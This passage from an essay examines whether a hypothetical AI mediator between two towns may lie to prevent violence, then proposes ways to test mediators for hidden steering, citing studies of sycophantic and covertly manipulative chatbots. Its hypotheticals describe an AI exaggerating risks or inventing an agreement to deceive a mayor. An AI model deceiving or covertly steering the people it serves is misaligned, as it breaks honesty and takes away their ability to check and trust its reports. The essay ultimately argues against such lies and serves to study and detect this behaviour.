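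Project Syndicate gives a historical case that might pass the test. President Kennedy misled the public about withdrawing American nuclear warheads from Turkey, which was part of the deal that ended the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. Many people would forgive that, given the alternative. But Kennedy misled the public, not the Soviet government he had made the deal with, so the case is little help in deciding whether lying to a party can be justified.

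### Five objections

The AI may have misjudged the danger. The mayor could be bluffing to get the AI to pressure Northbank. A defender of the lie can reply that doing nothing is also risky, and that the AI should look for independent evidence, such as reports of men gathering near the bridge. That would prevent some mistakes, but it would not remove Kant's worry about what happens after a lie. Suppose the mayor passes on the good news, and Southbank's traders set off early to be first across and run into an armed barricade in the dark. An honest warning can also have bad consequences, but then the mayor has the facts and is responsible for what he does with them. On Korsgaard's reading of Kant, a liar takes that decision away from other people and is therefore responsible for the result.

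The mayor may also discover the lie during the dispute. He could phone Northbank at midnight, and by the following afternoon he will see that the blockade is still there. The defender can reply that a few hours are enough to get the drivers off the bridge and the police onto it, which is a good answer if somebody uses the time. Otherwise, the lie only postpones the attack, and the AI must then deal with an angrier mayor who no longer believes anything it tells him.

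The lie would also harm other mediators. In *Sissela Bok*, an interview with the journalist Bill Moyers, Bok says that secrets tend to come out in the long run and that one exposed deceiver casts suspicion on everyone else in public life. The defender will answer that thirty lives tonight matter more than a vague loss of trust, and that people would forgive a lie that saved them. But people can forgive a lie and still be less likely to believe the next message. Another mayor, on the eve of another attack, might approve of what the AI did at the bridge and assume that it is doing the same to him. If he therefore disbelieves a true message, an attack that it could have prevented will go ahead. Those deaths also belong in the fourth premise, and nobody knows how to estimate them.

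Preventing violence can also preserve an injustice. If the AI lied to Northbank to end the blockade, Southbank could go on drawing the disputed water with less reason to negotiate. The defender can reply that stopping an attack for one night doesn't settle who gets the water. That is true of the message to the mayor, as long as nobody signs anything while he believes it, but not when a mediator uses the emergency to push through a permanent deal, which may also fail once the pressure is gone. If the threats usually come from the side that wants change, a mediator who always calms the threatening side will usually favour the side that is content with things as they are.

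Finally, nobody authorised the AI to decide who should be deceived. A defender can point out that a passer-by who sees an attack coming doesn't need permission to intervene, but a passer-by hasn't promised anything. Fairwater's notice commits the AI to honesty, which is partly why the mayor listens to it. In *Speech Matters*, Seana Shiffrin allows people to lie to the murderer about where his victim is, because the usual presumption of truthfulness is suspended there. But Mahon notes that she does not allow it after a promise to tell the truth, and that she also objects to negotiators misleading hostage-takers about whether their demands will be met. On this view, the AI has less freedom to lie than a passer-by would.

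### Refusing, delaying, exaggerating and inventing

People use the emergency argument to defend four acts that need different justifications.

| Act | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to pass on a threat | Northbank writes, "Come near the bridge and we'll burn your pumps," and the AI tells Northbank it won't forward this | The threat would inflame the dispute, and Southbank can stay safe without seeing it |
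| Delaying a message | The AI holds back Northbank's rejection of an offer until the drivers have left | People are in danger, and a short delay would protect them without putting anyone else at serious risk |
| Exaggerating a risk | The AI tells the mayor that his attack will almost certainly fail, though it thinks the chances are even | Premises 1 to 5, including that an honest estimate would not stop him |
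| Inventing a fact | The AI tells the mayor that Northbank has agreed to lift the blockade | Premises 1 to 5, with a strong enough reason to override Northbank's right not to have words put in its mouth |

Refusing to pass on a threat is the easiest to defend, because the sender knows the AI has refused and can use another channel. But a threat can also alert people to danger. If Northbank threatens Southbank's pumps and two people are working the night shift there, the AI has to tell them they may be in danger, even if it leaves out Northbank's wording.

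A delay leaves Southbank making decisions with old information, so it is defensible for a few hours but not for a week. If the mayor asks whether Northbank has replied, the AI can say that it isn't passing on any messages tonight, but it would be lying if it said "not yet".

Exaggeration is harder to justify as necessary than invention, although it sounds milder. The AI can tell the mayor that his attack has an even chance of failing and describe what would happen to him if it did. If that doesn't worry him, an exaggerated chance of failure may not either. Exaggeration can also do damage for longer. The mayor will find out by the next afternoon that Northbank has not withdrawn, but if the AI exaggerates his chance of failure, he may go on underestimating his own strength throughout the talks about water.

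The AI could be justified in inventing the withdrawal only if it had confirmed the attack, could not reach the drivers or the police, and had already failed to talk the mayor out of it. A human mediator who lied under those conditions would deserve more thanks than blame.

### Emergency powers agreed in advance

The towns could decide beforehand what the AI may do in an emergency. Fairwater's notice promises not to omit threats and to keep private sessions private, so they would need to agree to exceptions, such as these:

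> If two independent sources indicate that an armed attack is likely within 24 hours, the AI may refuse to pass on threats and may hold other messages for up to 12 hours. It may warn the police and anyone in danger, even if it learned of the danger in a private session. It will log everything it does under this clause, and an independent examiner will give both councils the log within seven days. A council that voted while the AI was holding back a message may vote again.

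This clause doesn't give the AI any power to lie, because a mayor who remembered that power would doubt any good news once he had announced an attack. Mahon argues that nobody can agree to a particular deception, because they would then know about it, or to deception in general, because that would destroy the trust it depends on. The claim about deception in general goes too far, since Northbank could still act on the word "strong" under the announced disclosure rule. But a power to lie in emergencies could work only against an attacker who didn't realise that the AI had found out, and anyone planning a secret attack would wonder whether it had.

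Even the honest version has a drawback. If the mayor knows that the AI will warn the police, he may keep his plan to himself, and then nobody gets a warning. Nobody gets a chance to talk him out of it either, which some people who confide such a plan may be hoping for.

If deception is ever unavoidable, a public body could authorise the police to carry it out in their own name. Nathan gives judges a central role in overseeing undercover policing, and The Conversation's *Undercover policing is a necessary evil* calls for strong accountability and for deception to be a last resort. A judge would be better placed to authorise it than the regional government, which has its own reasons for wanting the bridge open. The mayor has reason to be wary of the police, so a lie from them would not exploit his trust in the mediator.

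The examiner's report should also consider what the towns are owed. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2024), in *Policing, undercover policing and ‘dirty hands’*, discuss a model in which undercover work inevitably puts officers in situations where every option is morally problematic. That model would suggest apologising even to the mayor. Nathan rejects it, and on his view only innocent people might be owed anything, such as a Northbank councillor who lost a night of bargaining because of the delay.

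### Should an AI follow a stricter rule than a human?

A human mediator might have to decide only once in a career whether to lie to prevent violence, and nobody could say in advance what she would do. An AI's policy is much easier to discover, because its developer may publish the principles behind it and anyone with access to the same model can simulate an emergency and see whether it lies. Once people know that it lies to prevent violence, they will doubt its reassurances when violence is close.

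Its mistakes would also add up. Suppose one system mediates 10,000 tense disputes, 20 of which are hours away from an attack. It correctly predicts 18 of those attacks, and wrongly predicts an attack in 1 per cent of the other 9,980 disputes, or about 100. If it lied every time it predicted an attack, it would lie in about 118 disputes, and no attack would have been coming in about 100 of them.

The policy would stop 18 attacks in return for 100 needless lies only if every lie worked. Someone could reasonably accept that trade, but fewer lies would work as people learned about the policy, while the false alarms would continue. Parties could also cause false alarms on purpose. Northbank might feed the AI fake evidence of an attack so that it misleads Southbank, and a trick that worked on one copy of the system would probably work on the others.

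The case against a stricter rule for AI mediators is that the drivers' lives are worth the same whether their mediator is a person or a program. If thirty people died because an AI was honest where a human would have saved them with a lie, the rule's success across 10,000 disputes would be little comfort. But an AI can contact all thirty drivers, both councils and the police within a minute, so it should run out of honest options less often than a human with one phone. And if Northbank really agrees to withdraw, the mayor is more likely to believe an AI that is known never to lie.

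These advantages won't save everyone, but they are enough to justify a stricter rule for AI mediators. They should never exaggerate or invent anything, even in an emergency, though they may refuse to pass on threats and briefly delay messages within limits the parties have agreed. The AI should also alert a person at Fairwater, who might still decide to lie to the mayor and answer for it afterwards. If she does, she should lie in her own name, because sending the lie through the AI would give the towns as much reason to doubt its messages as if it had chosen to lie itself.

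## How to test an AI mediator for steering

A rule against exaggerating and inventing protects the towns only if somebody can check whether their AI mediator follows it. Northbank can't do this alone, because it sees only its own half of the conversation and has no other dispute to compare its treatment with. An outside tester, such as a university or a firm that both towns trust, could run the five tests below. Researchers have run the first on AI mediators and facilitators. The other four are still proposals for mediation, although researchers have run similar tests on other AI systems.

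| Test | What the tester needs | What would suggest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outcomes with and without the mediator | Many similar disputes | The terms shift in one direction |
| Swap the parties' names | The model and a written record of a dispute | The advice follows the name instead of the facts |
| Compare private messages | Both sides' private chats | The two sides hear conflicting claims about the same thing |
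| Check summaries against transcripts | The full transcript | One side's points go missing more often |
| Ask again after full disclosure | The parties and an account of what the AI did | A party withdraws its support once it knows |

### Why satisfied parties prove little

Counting settlements and asking the parties how happy they are would be easier, but these measures can miss steering. Some benchmarks for AI mediators take roughly this approach. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) had eight leading models mediate simulated conflicts and scored them on how far they closed the gap between the parties' positions. Even the best model closed only about a third of the gap that remained without a mediator. The benchmark is a reasonable test of skill, but a dishonest mediator can also score well on it. In the blockade example, the AI that always told Northbank that Southbank was strong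 got the most settlements.

Satisfaction is no better a test, because a party that the AI has deceived doesn't know it has anything to complain about. People may also enjoy treatment that makes their dispute worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering version came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. In the charity experiment, the participants who cared most about the outcome were the most eager to have a facilitator.

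Having experts rate the mediation instead of the parties doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), three legal experts rated satisfaction in the same 50 simulated mediations. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.34, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Comparing outcomes with and without the mediator

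The most direct test is to decide at random which disputes get the mediator, then compare the terms reached with and without it. The charity experiment did this with its facilitators, which is how the researchers noticed that one charity was losing money. The comparison can reveal a shift in the terms even if the tester doesn't know how the AI causes it.

However, the test measures an average, so pushes in opposite directions cancel out. If the AI favours whichever town pays its fees, and the northern town pays in half the disputes, the average northern share won't change. The tester therefore has to sort the outcomes by anything that might attract favour, such as who pays or who writes more. A shift in the average also isn't proof of wrongdoing, because a good mediator might stop a town from using aggression to get extra water.

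Small shifts are hard to detect because outcomes vary so much anyway. Suppose a tester stages a series of practice disputes and runs each one twice, once with the mediator and once without. Northbank's share changes between the two runs by an amount that varies from dispute to dispute, with a standard deviation of 15 units. If the mediator costs Northbank 3 units on average, the standardised effect, *d*, is 3/15, or 0.2. Parisi and colleagues give a formula for the number of pairs a tester needs:

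pairs = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

The value of *z*₁ is 1.960 if the tester accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a shift where there is none. The value of *z*₂ is 0.842 if the tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift of this size. The formula gives (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.2², or about 196.3, so the tester needs 197 pairs. Detecting a shift half as large would take about four times as many.

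Dropouts further raise the number of groups needed. Parisi and colleagues planned their second study to detect an effect of 0.19. They used a stricter threshold of 2.5 per cent because they were testing two facilitators, and the formula then gives 264 groups. They recruited enough people for 265 but had to exclude every group that lost a member, which left 225.

Two real towns divide their river only once, so a tester who wants real outcomes has to compare different disputes. Detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in one side's share would take 393 disputes with the mediator and 393 without. A company that handles rental deposits might have that many in a month. Peace talks are too rare for this test. Beardsley's data on international crises included only 131 with mediation, and those involved many different mediators.

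With 20 pairs, a shift would have to be about nine units or more for the tester to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. An operator could therefore truthfully report "no evidence of steering" after 20 disputes while a town was losing five units of water.

Checking more outcomes raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a tester checks 20 outcomes, such as water shares, costs and deadlines, and the mediator affects none of them. If the outcomes are independent and each has a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Dividing the 5 per cent by 20 brings the overall risk back to about 5 per cent, but raises the number of pairs needed from 197 to 374. The tester needs fewer pairs if they name one main outcome in advance and treat a shift in any other as a reason to run a new test.

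### Swapping the parties' names

A tester can run a swap test thousands of times without involving any parties, which makes it useful for rare disputes. The tester gives the mediator a record of the river talks and asks for a proposal, then swaps the towns' names throughout the record and asks again. Suppose the town with the new irrigation intake gets 48 units under its real name, Southbank, and 54 when the record calls it Northbank. Since only the names changed, being called Northbank adds 3 units to a town's share and being called Southbank takes 3 away.

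Language models can give different answers to almost identical questions, so the tester also needs to know how much the proposals vary by chance. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models on decisions such as whom to interview or whether to approve a loan. Changing only punctuation or swapping a word for a synonym flipped about 5 per cent of the decisions. Changing people's names or other demographic details flipped 2.2 per cent, which is within that range of chance variation.

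Changing the prestige of a source flipped 5.8 per cent of decisions overall, barely above the noise, but 22.6 per cent of investment recommendations. A mediator might therefore pass a test that swaps names and still favour the town that hired the more famous engineers, so the tester should swap the engineers' credentials as well.

Swapping the parties' names in a well-known conflict can produce a record that makes no sense. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) asked four models to choose between rival national accounts of historical events. In disputes between the United States and China, one model, Llama 4 Maverick, rejected both accounts 26 per cent of the time when each carried the correct country's name, and 76 per cent of the time when the names were swapped. The increase may only show that the model detected the wrong labels. Invented disputes avoid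 this problem, but they can't reveal a bias that depends on what the model knows about the real parties.

### Comparing what each side hears

A mediator that misleads both towns equally can pass the swap test. To catch it, the tester has to compare the towns' private chats with the mediator, listing the factual claims and predictions in each and matching those on the same subject. If the AI told Northbank that the blockade would almost certainly fail and told Southbank that it would almost certainly hold, it misled at least one of them.

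Two chats can also be one-sided without contradicting each other. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes a way to measure this. The researchers listed considerations for and against each choice in a set of decision tasks, then had a language model record which ones a chatbot raised in 10,022 conversations. In a sample, the model's ratings correlated highly with those of human raters. A tester could do the same with reasons to settle and reasons to hold out. If each town heard nine reasons to settle and one to hold out, the AI was pushing both to settle, even if all ten reasons were true.

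Klem and Peters (2026) ran the closest existing test of what an AI tells opposing sides, in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. They took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They gave four models each story twice, once from each person's point of view, and asked whether the narrator was at fault. The forum had blamed one of the two people in each conflict, so a model that cleared both was probably telling each what they wanted to hear.

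The results depended on how the researchers accessed the model. DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82 per cent of conflicts through the programmers' interface, but in only 43 per cent through the consumer website. ChatGPT, by contrast, cleared both 24 percentage points more often on its website. Someone who tests the model through the programmers' interface could therefore pass a mediator that behaves differently in the app the towns use. Testers should use that same app, with the same settings.

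Automated comparison also makes mistakes. For *ProMediate* (2025), people checked 200 attitudes that a language model had extracted from negotiations, and judged 83.5 per cent correct and 11 per cent wrong. If errors are independent, both halves of a comparison would be correct about 70 per cent of the time at that rate. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* adds that models may interpret conversations from an overly Western perspective, which could make such errors more common in some disputes. A person should therefore read the original messages before accusing a mediator of lying.

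Anyone who checks the AI's private messages to both towns will see both towns' secrets. Fairwater's notice lets an independent examiner open the sealed copy of those messages only after a complaint of deception, and a town that believes a lie won't complain. Routine checks would need a broader clause, such as one letting the examiner open a random sample of disputes and report only whether the AI broke its rules. Even then, the examiner would miss a false claim that the AI made to both towns, unless there was independent evidence to check it against.

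### Checking summaries for omissions

To test a summary, the tester lists the important points in the transcript, marks those the summary leaves out and counts the omissions on each side. If the summary leaves out one in ten of Northbank's points and four in ten of Southbank's, the difference needs a good explanation.

A low count may mean only that the checker is lenient. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI systems that write up medical consultations, tested for this. A panel of AI models had confirmed almost no omissions, so the researchers had a model re-examine 40 suspected omissions that the panel had dismissed. It classified three of them as real. Even this check may have been too lenient, because the model had also been part of the panel.

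The tester also has to decide which points matter, and the people who made them may disagree with that choice. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* let participants say whether they held a minority opinion, then compared how well the summaries represented those who did and those who didn't. A tester could have each council mark its five most important points before it sees the summary. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* cites evidence that AI summaries change with the order of the contributions, so the tester should also shuffle the contributions and check whether different points disappear.

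Checking a summary against the transcript of the joint session would not reveal everything the AI withheld. If Southbank's engineers sent their measurements to the AI privately and it never passed them on, the measurements wouldn't be in the transcript.

### Asking the parties again after full disclosure

Records can show what the AI did, but not whether the towns would have minded. A tester could tell the councils about the AI's instructions, what it left out and any claims it had reason to doubt, and then ask whether they still endorse the agreement. Steering does less harm to a council that would have signed anyway than to one that feels tricked.

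Nobody has run this test on an AI mediator. The nearest equivalent is an experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), where 488 people asked a chatbot for advice without knowing that it had a harmful aim. The researchers then revealed the aim and had the participants rate the advice again. The ratings fell, but the participants were rating advice, not a binding agreement with another party.

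In mediation, full disclosure could also betray confidences. If Northbank learned that Southbank would have accepted 40 units, it might regret settling for 50, even if the mediator had been honest. The tester should reveal how the AI behaved but not the other side's limits. The tester should also ask each council about the terms and the AI's methods in separate questions, because a council can be happy with its share of the water but angry about how the agreement was reached.

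Even then, the answers are hard to interpret. A council may forgive a lie after a wet summer but resent the same lie in a drought. People may also feel uneasy after reading any long account of how an AI influenced them. To allow for that unease, the tester needs a comparison group that used a mediator with no hidden aim and received an equally detailed account. Smith and colleagues had no such group.

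For the two towns, the best time to ask would be the seven days between the final text and the vote. The councils could still reject the agreement then, so disclosure would protect them as well as test the mediator.

### Do warnings make people more discerning?

These tests may come too late for parties who are already talking to the AI, so researchers have also tried to protect people during the conversation. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues published an interface they had built called DISARM. In their study, 238 participants used it and 250 talked to the same chatbot without it. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM warned users that it might be manipulative. It also tagged each suspect reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open the reply to see the suspicious phrase, how the tactic might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve.

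Without DISARM, people's beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the view the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points with it. DISARM had this large effect even though fewer than one in twenty of users' messages challenged the chatbot's motives and about 40 per cent showed no resistance.

DISARM could label the chatbot's tactics because the researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. A dishonest operator would not provide this information. The researchers also tried having a language model detect the tactics from the text alone, but its labels barely agreed with those of two human annotators (a kappa of 0.11 at best), who agreed with each other only moderately. The experiment shows what DISARM could do with a nearly perfect detector, which doesn't exist yet.

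Parties can be given a general warning about AI persuasion even without a tool that detects steering. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which an AI tried to change the views of a total of 3,208 Americans on political issues. Beforehand, some participants read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident while presenting information selectively, and that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by about 48 per cent. In the second experiment, some participants were also told which way the AI would argue, but this made no detectable difference.

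Both results are consistent with people getting better at recognising manipulation, but also with people just listening less. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test the warning with an honest AI too. Suppose that, without a warning, a manipulative mediator and an honest one each move a council's estimate of its chances by 12 points. If the warning cuts this to 4 points for the manipulative mediator and 11 for the honest one, it has made the council more discerning. If it cuts both to 4, it has made the council more distrustful, so that it discounts good advice along with bad. Neither experiment included an honest AI, so nobody knows which explanation is closer to the truth.

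Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's trust in generative AI as a whole, which is some evidence against a general loss of trust. But someone can keep trusting AI in general and still dismiss a particular true message. In their first experiment, the AI used facts with some people and emotional appeals with others, and they found no sign that the warning's effect differed between the two. If the warning had made people more discerning, one might expect it to weaken the facts less than the emotional appeals. However, the facts were one-sided, so some scepticism about them was reasonable too.

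In the DISARM experiment, general trust in AI fell in both groups after people learned about the hidden aim. The belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell more among those who had used the interface.

Distrust would be harmful in mediation because honest warnings can look like manipulation. If the AI truthfully tells Northbank that a blockade could get people killed, a crude detector might flag this as an appeal to fear. A council that wanted the blockade anyway would then have an excuse to ignore the warning.

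A warning to the towns should therefore tell them to be suspicious and explain how to check a claim. It could suggest that they ask the AI for its evidence and for the best argument against its own proposal, then show both to the town's engineer. An honest mediator should be able to answer, but one that had invented Southbank's three months of supplies would have to invent the evidence too.
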